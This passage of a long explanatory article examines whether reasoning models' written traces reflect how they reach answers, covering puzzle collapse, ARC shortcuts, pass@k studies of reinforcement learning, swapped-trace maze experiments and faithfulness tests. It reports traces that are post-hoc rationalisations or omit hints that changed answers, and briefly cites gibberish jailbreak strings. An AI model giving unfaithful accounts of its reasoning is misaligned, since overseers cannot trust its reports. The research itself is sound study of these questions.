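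A constant error rate does not fit all the results, though. An error rate high enough to spoil most solutions by about move 40 would also spoil many 31-move solutions, yet Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. Its first error also came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise as the puzzle grows, even though the rule for choosing the next move stays the same. Random sampling of tokens does not explain this either. With eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of attempts with sampling, but failed when the Apple team made it always choose its most likely token.

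The theoretical limits on transformers don't predict the failure either, since attention can look up each disk's position in a single pass by finding that disk's latest move in the text. The models failed because they were not reliable enough.

When Lawsen asked the models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He took this as proof that they understand the method, but the program is a textbook example that a model could have retrieved. The Apple team excluded programs for this reason.

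The reasoning models of 2025 could produce a correct method and still fail to carry it out in text over a few hundred moves. This is evidence that they weren't following a procedure on these puzzles. It is weaker evidence that they had no method at all, since a person who knows the method would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. We can infer little from these failures about shorter puzzles, where the reasoning traces improved results.

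### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and to models as recent as GPT-5 Pro, and again reported a collapse as the puzzles grew. Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how companies trained models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the problem. He may be right, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on the newer models.

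The nearest published test uses a different task. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is 0 or 1, and the formula adds them in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. At each stage, a model receives the terms found so far and a batch of inputs with their outputs, and must name the next term. If an output is 1 and two known terms contribute 1 each, these cancel, so the next term must have contributed the 1. The more terms the model already has, the more cancelling it must do to find the next one.

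The experimenters supplied the earlier terms themselves, so mistakes could not build up from one stage to the next. They also generated the formulas at random, which makes it very unlikely that a model had seen them in training. Success still fell sharply as the number of known terms grew. Smaller models failed sooner, but frontier models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed too. This drop did not occur when the models could write and run code.

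This suggests that long exact computation in text remains unreliable in models newer than the ones Bubeck called obsolete, though it does not refute his claim about Apple's puzzles. A system that can run code can move that computation out of the trace, so it can succeed where the trace alone would fail.

Kambhampati calls the limit that Apple found an "inference horizon". He told Quanta Magazine that newer models seem to have extended it, though unevenly, and that most of the time they probably still don't learn the algorithm. A longer horizon alone doesn't show whether they have learned it, because the improvement could come from following a method with fewer mistakes or from having more examples to draw on.

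### Right answers by unintended rules

Success is also hard to interpret. In the ARC family of puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers meant these puzzles to test abstract concepts such as "inside" or "above". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models that get the right grid have found the intended concept. The study used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles built around 16 such concepts.

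The team asked three reasoning models to give the output grid and state the rule behind it in words. They then sorted the rules by hand according to whether each one captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit the examples.

One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary codes and the rule produced a wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude got the right grid with an unintended rule, sorting the least frequent values and picking the second.

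The table gives the results when models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with the intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids with a rule nobody could classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
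| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |

Judged on grids alone, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but its correct grids were more likely than theirs to come from a rule the designers had not intended. For 52% of its wrong grids, o3 gave an unintended rule that fitted all the examples but failed on the test grid.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because someone looking at coloured squares cannot exploit the numbers that encode them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. Sorting the rules also requires judgement, though four annotators who independently classified 192 rules agreed on about 85% of them.

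A stated rule might also misdescribe how the model found its answer. The team found that the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, including cases where the grid was wrong. This makes the rules reasonable evidence, but it does not prove that the rule produced the grid. The rules were also part of the final answer, so the study does not show whether the hidden traces were faithful. When the team ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles, a model's three rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe tendencies across many puzzles better than a fixed strategy for any one of them.

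Scores can also understate how much of a puzzle a model has worked out. When o3 received the grids as pictures, it produced the right grid for 29% of puzzles but the intended rule for 40%. It often found the rule but failed to produce the grid that followed from it.

A small follow-up avoids the problem of interpreting stated rules. The team replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder second version of ARC, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The team calls the result preliminary, but it suggests that part of the original score depended on familiarity with the usual encoding. That supports a role for retrieval, though the model still solved most of the original puzzles in a notation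 it had probably seldom seen.

These shortcuts show that a correct grid is not enough to tell which method produced it. The models may still perform intermediate computation when they use a shortcut, since sorting shapes by size and colour code takes several steps.

### Olympiad medals and an open problem

The successes in mathematics are hard to reconcile with a different set of explanations. In 2025, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in one shot. The problem had been a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

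In both cases the output was a proof. A lucky guess can produce a correct number but is very unlikely to produce a correct proof of several pages. High scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, are weaker evidence against guessing because software checks only the final answer. A proof in the output still does not show that the hidden trace contained the same argument or that the model found the steps in that order.

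Simple retrieval cannot explain how a model solved an open problem, because nobody had written the solution down. Kambhampati has a broader hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and combine familiar-looking steps into a plausible result that someone can then verify. A new proof made from known techniques fits this description, but so does much of what mathematicians do. Almost any success is compatible with the hypothesis unless it specifies how much a new combination can differ from its sources.

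Success on hard problems also makes it harder to argue that the answer was already fixed before the trace. The model would have had to settle on a research-level proof in a single pass, and the theory gives good reason to doubt that a fixed number of layers could do so much serial work. The trace probably contributed to the answer, but we can't tell from success alone whether its meaning mattered.

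External software can explain some results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs, so a correct result may depend as much on Lean rejecting bad proofs as on the system generating good ones. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the unit distance proof was produced this way, he replied that humans reason without Lean. If the model also reasoned without Lean, a proof checker does not explain this result.

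The remaining possibility is that the success came from many attempts. "One shot" rules out repeated attempts at this problem, but a single success doesn't show how often the model fails. If a company tries a model on a hundred open problems and reports the one it solves, the model may still have only a 1% chance of solving a problem of this kind. Even a 1% chance per attempt is useful when software can check the solutions, because 300 attempts will include at least one success 95% of the time.

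### Counting several attempts: pass@k

The effect of many attempts is also central to a dispute about training. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far more accurate than its base model. This training may have given the model new abilities, or made it more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally.

To separate the two, researchers use a measure called pass@k. They sample k outputs for each problem and count it as solved if at least one of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

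pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. The average scores are:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 58% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model is ahead when each gets ten, because it occasionally solves a problem that the trained model can no longer solve.

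Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

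The team concluded that this training makes models sample correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't add new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's outputs, though the team tested this on only two problems. Some of the base model's correct solutions already contained the kind of reflection that people often credit to reinforcement learning.

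Distillation, which trains a model on traces from a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model outscored its base model at every k the team tested. The team infers that the traces gave the model new reasoning patterns.

### New ability or greater reliability

A base model given hundreds of attempts might get right answers from bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. They found at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 problems, and for five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge.

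*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) pursued the objection with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the trace and the answer are correct. A smaller language model judged each trace several times. The base model had often reached right answers through flawed steps, and the training looked better under the stricter measure. The two findings are compatible, since a model can produce one sound solution among many flawed ones. Both are about whether the traces are valid, so neither shows that the model used the steps it wrote.

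*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a more direct challenge. It followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a noticeable fraction became solvable during training. At the same time, the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model solves new ones.

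Chance may account for part of that fraction. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A fresh batch of 256 attempts from the same model would then solve the problem 23% of the time. A second experiment is harder to explain by chance. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's level.

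Other work treats the losses as a defect of the usual training method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should preserve rare correct solutions, make common ones more reliable and discover new ones, but that rewarding right answers mainly makes common solutions more reliable. A method that protects problems the base model seldom solves did better, mostly because the trained model could still solve more of them.

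*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. It identified problems near or beyond the base model's limit, supplied guidance from a teacher, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the guidance introduced. This shows that training can extend the limit, but the new patterns came from the teacher, which is close to what Yue and colleagues found with distillation.

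Shojaee and colleagues found that models without long traces matched reasoning models on a common mathematics benchmark when given the same number of tokens for repeated attempts. With equal tokens, they still did worse on the medium-sized Apple puzzles. Repeated attempts evidently do not always make up for the lack of a long trace, and mathematics benchmarks may be a poor way to measure the difference.

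A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. Training mostly makes a model more reliable on the kinds of problems it already solves, but may bring out something new on problems near the limit of its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) leans towards the view that training improves reliability, reporting that it changed which outputs a model produced but left the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

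The two sides may disagree less than their wording suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of its steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, and 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will complete the solution in 37% of attempts. By the pass@256 measure it has gained a new ability, although it could already perform every step.

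## Experiments that change the steps used in training

A model's final answers rarely show whether its trace had to make sense. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the traces in its training data. They train copies of one model on the same problems and correct answers, and vary only the text between them. One copy might learn that 29 + 57 = 86 from the correct working, another from the working for 34 + 18, and a third from the answer alone. If correct working teaches a method that the model then carries out in its trace, the first copy should do best on new sums. If the second copy does equally well, any gain over the third does not depend on working that fits the problem.

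The experimenter also has to judge whether the trained model's own traces are valid. This is hard with a model such as R1, which can write pages of loose English about a small puzzle. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training small models to find routes through mazes, using traces that a program can check.

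### Learning from a search algorithm

The traces came from A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm for finding a shortest route. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It ranks each open cell by

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell and h is an estimate of the steps from there to the goal. In these mazes, h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows its steps back to the start to obtain the route.

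Suppose the start is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 3). The neighbouring cell (2, 1) has g = 1 and h = 2 + 2 = 4, so f = 5. The cell (1, 0) has g = 1 and h = 3 + 3 = 6, so f = 7. A* explores (2, 1) before (1, 0) because its f is lower. The trace records "create 2 1 c1 c4" when A* adds (2, 1) to the open list and "close 2 1 c1 c4" when A* explores it. For a maze of 30 by 30 cells, the trace can be thousands of tokens long.

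Each model had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and was trained from scratch on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, a trace and a correct route. Some models trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Others trained on grids with walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the cells. The team tested both groups on new mazes of these two types and three others. Two of those, generated by Kruskal's algorithm and a depth-first method, also have no loops. The third, generated by a "drunkard's walk", consists of caves with open chambers.

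A program checks each trace by replaying its operations in order. It rejects the trace if any operation is malformed, enters a wall, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects the trace if the search never reaches the goal or leads to a different route from the one the model then gives. Neither the search nor the route has to be the best possible.

The model trained on correct traces for Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of those solutions followed a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that this share would be 100% if validity reliably predicted a right answer. This standard seems too strict, since someone can make one mistake in thousands of lines of working, recover, and still have relied on the rest. On familiar mazes, right answers and valid traces were closely associated.

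The evidence is stronger on harder mazes. The team trained another model on 50,000 mazes with A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16.2%, and barely half of those solutions had valid traces. A model that had learned A* as a procedure would have kept searching correctly on these longer problems.

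The Wilson model also sometimes gave a different route from the one its search had found. This happened in about one in six of its otherwise faultless searches across the five types of maze.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The team then shuffled the traces, pairing each maze and its correct route with the A* search of an unrelated maze. Models trained on these swapped traces learned to produce similar ones, which typically began at a cell other than the start and were never valid. The table shows the percentage of mazes that each model solved.

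| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, routes only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

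On Wilson mazes, swapped traces improved accuracy as much as correct ones did. In training on mazes with scattered walls, swapped traces worked far better than correct ones, both on the familiar type of maze and on caves. When the team repeated the scattered-wall training with different initial parameters, the model trained on swapped traces was still more accurate on every type. A different shuffle of the traces gave similar results.

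A swapped trace contains nothing about the maze the model is solving, so the model must have worked out the route from the maze's description. In this model, *gain* is true and *content* is false. The trace may still have helped during the test by providing thousands of extra positions for computation, as dots sometimes do. Or it may have helped only during training, because a model that has to predict A* searches learns how coordinates relate and which cells are neighbours. Testing the swapped model without its trace would distinguish between these explanations.

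The lower scores of the model with correct traces suggest that, unlike the swapped model, it used its traces. This may have lowered its accuracy, because mistakes in a trace cause errors only in a model that relies on it. The model's search often went wrong. With scattered walls, 31% of its outputs contained a malformed operation as their first error, compared with 4% for the swapped model.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

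In a further experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was lower when some of the traces were swapped for irrelevant ones than when none or all were. It was 65% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three quarters. With all of them swapped, it was about as high as with none, or higher. If irrelevant traces simply added noise, accuracy should have fallen steadily as their share of the training data rose.

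Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. Another explanation for the dip gives correctness a role. A model trained on a mixture has to learn how to read a route off a relevant trace, how to find a route without help, and when to do each. It has fewer examples of each skill than a model that needs only one.

The dip also disappeared with further training. After reinforcement learning, the model with a quarter of its traces swapped solved 83% of Wilson mazes, compared with 88% for the model with half swapped and 91% for the model with three quarters swapped. Models trained on more irrelevant traces now did better, even though only 13% of the last model's solutions had a valid trace.

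### Reinforcement learning and valid traces

The reinforcement learning in these experiments used 10,000 new mazes, with the same type of advantage and the same 16 outputs per problem as R1-Zero. It raised accuracy on nearly every type of maze the models could already solve. On Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model improved from 79.9% to 89.6% and the swapped model from 83.3% to 99.5%.

After reinforcement learning, the share of correct solutions with a valid trace rose slightly in the Wilson model, from about 97% to 98%. In the scattered-wall model it fell from 81% to 43%, while accuracy on the same mazes rose from 56% to 89%. Out of 100 mazes, the scattered-wall model solved about 46 after a valid trace and 11 after an invalid one before reinforcement learning, and about 39 and 50 afterward. All of the improvement therefore came from routes that followed an invalid search. These searches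 were most often invalid because the model closed a cell that was not on the open list.

This is possible because the reward depended only on the route, just as R1-Zero's accuracy reward depended only on the answer. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME therefore isn't evidence that its steps became more valid. The maze results don't show that R1-Zero's steps became less valid either, since validity both rose and fell in the maze experiments.

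### Models that already know language

A maze model works only with coordinates, whereas the words in a commercial model's trace had uses long before the model was trained to solve problems. Tests on pretrained models are therefore important, but their results so far conflict.

Kambhampati and colleagues report a replication by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) with Llama and Qwen models. It used questions that can be broken into smaller ones with checkable answers. Two sets of training examples had correct answers, but one had correct traces and the other had incorrect traces. Models trained on correct traces often gave correct answers after incorrect steps, and models trained on incorrect traces scored higher overall.

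The same group found that R1's long, wandering traces were better for training smaller models than traces that people could easily follow. The group also cites Dacheng Li and colleagues, who trained a model on mathematical traces full of wrong calculations and still saw large improvements over the base model. It counts Dualformer, a maze model that learned from A* traces with steps removed, as further evidence that wrong traces help. Dualformer seems like weak evidence for this, because removing steps does not make the remaining ones false.

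Valmeekam and colleagues also repeated their own experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, using 50,000 Wilson mazes and A* traces in structured English. They describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but the accuracies suggest otherwise:

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
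| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The model trained on correct traces beat the one trained on swapped traces on all five types of maze. Training on swapped traces gave worse results than training without traces on four of the five. The team points out that the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes, but training on routes alone produced the same improvement. On depth-first mazes, where there was room to improve, only training on correct traces helped, and that model's correct solutions all followed a valid search.

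This test used only one model, and the team notes that it may have encountered maze problems before. But of the models tested in the paper, it is the closest to a commercial one, and the relevance of the traces affected its performance. Together with the question-answering study, this result suggests that whether correct steps help depends on the task and on what the model has already learned.

### Does a longer trace mean more effort?

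Companies and researchers often describe a long trace as a sign that a model is thinking harder about a difficult problem. In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues could compare the length of the model's trace with the length of the real A* trace, which measures how much searching a maze requires.

For the Wilson model on Wilson mazes, ranking the mazes by either length gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02. The team also gave the Wilson model 100 grids in which the start and the goal lay in open space. A* solves these with very little work, but the model solved only five. It often kept generating search steps until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

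Trace length therefore correlated with difficulty only on familiar mazes, where imitating A* traces is enough to produce the right length. Elsewhere, a long trace was more likely to mean that the problem was unlike the training data. This fits poorly with the idea that the model judges how hard a problem is and adjusts its effort to match. But these models were trained only to imitate A*, with no reward for stopping early.

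R1-Zero's traces grew longer during reinforcement learning, so the model did not learn their length by imitation. DeepSeek presented the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute it to the way training assigns reward. The training program does not identify which tokens led to the right answer, so it divides the credit or blame for an output equally among all of them.

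In the earlier example with 16 outputs, each wrong one had an advantage of −0.58. Divided over 100 tokens, this is −0.0058 per token, and over 1,000 tokens it is −0.00058. Longer wrong outputs are therefore penalized less per token. However, the same division gives each token of a short right answer more credit than each token of a long one. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

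Even if the reward favours length, the extra tokens may be useful. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer outputs, which suggests that some of them were. A better test would change how training divides the reward. If accuracy kept rising while the traces stayed short, that would suggest longer traces contributed little to the improvement.

### The "mirage" experiments

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) kept the traces correct and changed the test problems, whereas the maze studies changed the traces. Goedecke thought this study's toy model was too small to reveal much about reasoning models, though the paper's latest version also covers larger models. The team trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to transform short strings of letters.

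One operation, F1, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. For APPL with the instruction "F1, then F2", the trace contains NCCY and the answer is CCYN. Zhao and colleagues examined three ways a test problem can differ from the training data.

*Task.* Models scored 100% on combinations of operations they had trained on. After training on three of the four pairs of F1 and F2, they scored 0.01% on the fourth. They scored 0% when the test included an operation they had never seen, but no solver could have known what the new symbol meant.

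A model trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. It tended to add or drop letters to match the training length.

*Format.* Accuracy fell as the team inserted, deleted or replaced more tokens in the question. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because replacing a letter or an operation with a noise token removes information needed for the answer.

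Pretrained models showed the same pattern after the team fine-tuned them on these tasks. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, both models scored 0% on problems with one operation and at most 0.26% on problems with three. With 5% noise in the question, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B.

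The errors are more informative than the scores. A model trained only on "F1, then F2" was given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then wrote F2 instead of F1 for the second and answered HFCU, which is the correct result of applying F2 to UHFC. The model misread the instruction but correctly carried out the step it had written.

Similarly, a model trained on "F1, then F2" still wrote the steps in that order when it had to apply F2 first. It got 100% of the answers right because these two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful reasoning. In the terms used here, the steps were invalid for the question, but they may have described exactly what the model did. When they replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, so that order mattered, accuracy on the new order was zero.

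These results are strong evidence against *procedure* in the models tested. They are weaker evidence about whether such models can learn a procedure, because the training data did little to require one. Training data made up only of four-letter strings doesn't show that length can vary. Nye and colleagues and Feng and colleagues trained models on a range of lengths, and those models extended somewhat beyond that range. In the string experiments, training on more varied lengths also improved results at new lengths. Fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for a model to quickly learn a new combination. The team regards this as a patch, but a model that can learn a combination from so few examples had probably already learned most of what the combination requires.

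The team also supports its view with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with probability 1 − δ and applies to any model, with or without a trace. It sets an upper limit on the error but doesn't imply that the error must grow as Δ increases. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which the error cannot exceed in any case. The case for the "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

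### Traces as prompt augmentations

If the meaning of a trace doesn't explain the gain, something else must. Kambhampati's description of models as doing "approximate retrieval" is about where their solutions come from. For the role of the trace, Kambhampati and colleagues offer a more specific idea, which they call speculative. They suggest that a trace is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it:

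P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

T is the task, PA is the added text, or "prompt augmentation", and LLM(x) is what the model produces after x. Training teaches the model to supply the addition itself, according to some function

PA = f(T, LLM)

The function depends on the model as well as the task, because text that helps one model may not help another. The group cites a precedent from research on jailbreaks, where adding strings of gibberish to a prompt can make a model drop its restrictions. They think a trace might work by making an unfamiliar problem resemble the training data more closely. The two ideas fit together, since a model that retrieves approximate solutions would benefit from text that steers it towards the right ones.

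No successful trace can refute the inequality itself, because the inequality only restates gain. A correct carry in an addition is also text that makes the right answer more likely. The hypothesis adds something new only if it includes the claim that the truth of the steps does not matter, or matters only because true steps resemble the training data. Under that version, changing one number in a trace to another equally ordinary number should do little harm. If the answer instead changes to exactly what follows from the false number, on problems the model has never seen, the hypothesis is either wrong or just another name for computation in the text. A model that kept producing valid traces and right answers on problems much longer than any in training would also count against it.

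The swapped-maze results fit the second formula poorly, although the group presents them as support. In that formula, the addition depends on the task, but a model trained on swapped traces has learned to produce text unrelated to its maze, so an addition chosen to suit the problem can't be what helped it.

The hypothesis is part of the group's broader case against calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking"; they prefer "derivational trace". They argue that the usual words lead users to trust wrong answers, and encourage researchers to treat length as a sign of effort and to make traces readable at the expense of accuracy. They think trust should come from checking the solution. Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that a trace may have a readable meaning, but think this may be an accident of training on human text, so nobody should rely on it. They exempt calls to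 external tools, which have to be in a form the tool can process.

They also say that no theory causally connects a trace's meaning to the answer. They overlook the theoretical results on long serial problems, where the answer has to depend on information stored in the trace. But that information need not be readable by people, so the group's main point still holds.

### What one model shows about another

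Small models trained on one narrow task may not represent frontier models. The difference in training is a stronger reason for doubt than the difference in size, because models of very different sizes failed in the same way in the string experiments. Frontier models learn from a huge variety of problems, in text where true steps usually lead to true conclusions, and Qwen3-8B's results suggest that such training can change which traces help. No equally clean experiment on a frontier model is likely, because outsiders know all the training data only for small models.

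Experiments with swapped traces show that a model can learn to solve mazes without meaningful steps, but not that a model trained on meaningful steps makes no use of them. Larger experiments of the same kind would not settle this, because two models can solve mazes equally often even if only one relies on its trace. To learn whether a particular model uses its trace, an experimenter has to change that model's trace and see what happens to the answer.

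## Experiments that edit the text or the question

To test whether a trained model uses its trace, an experimenter can edit the trace and have the model answer again, or change the question and check whether the trace mentions the change. The table shows the most common tests applied to the earlier trace for 29 + 57, "9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 = 8", and its answer, 86.

| Test | Example | Claim it bears on |
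|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop the trace after "9 + 7 = 16" and ask for the answer | *Dependence* on the missing steps |
| Planted error | Change "carry 1" to "carry 0" | *Content*, if the answer becomes 76 |
| Paraphrase | Replace "carry 1" with "take one ten across" | *Report*: if rewording removes the gain, the useful information was not in the ordinary meaning of the words |
| Shuffling | Put the sentences or words in random order | *Content*, and to a small extent *procedure* |
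| Deleting or resampling a step | Remove "carry 1", or let the model write something else there | *Dependence* on that step |
| Hint | Add "A professor thinks the answer is 76" to the question | *Report*, if the answer changes and the trace does not mention the professor |

No test in the table can confirm *report*. A test can show that a trace leaves out something important, but a trace that passes may still leave out something nobody tested.

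### Cutting traces short and planting errors

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the truncation, planted-error and paraphrase tests in roughly their current form. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

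In the truncation test, the team cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer, and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the science questions, the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote anything, so the trace was largely post-hoc rationalisation.

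In the planted-error test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the model under test continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the planted error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%. The paper calls this the closest option, but the right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer. The false number evidently affected the answer, as *content* requires.

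The two tests ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order, and that order was only weakly related to how much writing a trace raised accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than they did in any other set except AQuA. The trace must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

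Dependence on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the larger model did. In separate tests on addition, the trace had less effect with larger models and easier sums, probably because a model that can find the answer in one pass has less need for the steps. Whether a given model uses its trace can therefore vary from task to task.

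The team also had a language model reword the traces without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the traces' usefulness did not depend on their exact wording.

When a planted error doesn't change the answer, truncation can sometimes show whether the model ignored its trace or silently corrected the mistake. Suppose a model answers 76 without any steps, but 86 with a trace that contains "carry 0". It must have used the rest of the trace, even though the edit had no effect. The trace would still be an inaccurate report of how the model reached 86, because that answer requires a carry and the trace records none.

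Lanham and colleagues presented their tests as ways to rule out certain kinds of unfaithfulness, and noted that they had no independent view of what the model was really doing. Later papers often call the measurements themselves "faithfulness". *LIFT* (2025), for example, defines the "truncation faithfulness" of step *i* as

log P(answer | question, whole trace) − log P(answer | question, steps before *i*)

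If the answer has a probability of 90% after the whole trace and 30% after the first few steps, the result is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Despite its name, this quantity measures dependence. Similarly, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that a planted error changed models' answers more often when they had split the question into smaller ones than when they had written an ordinary chain of thought. This is good evidence that the answers depended more on the steps, but not that the steps described the models' reasoning more accurately.

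### The claim that 30% to 60% of steps barely matter

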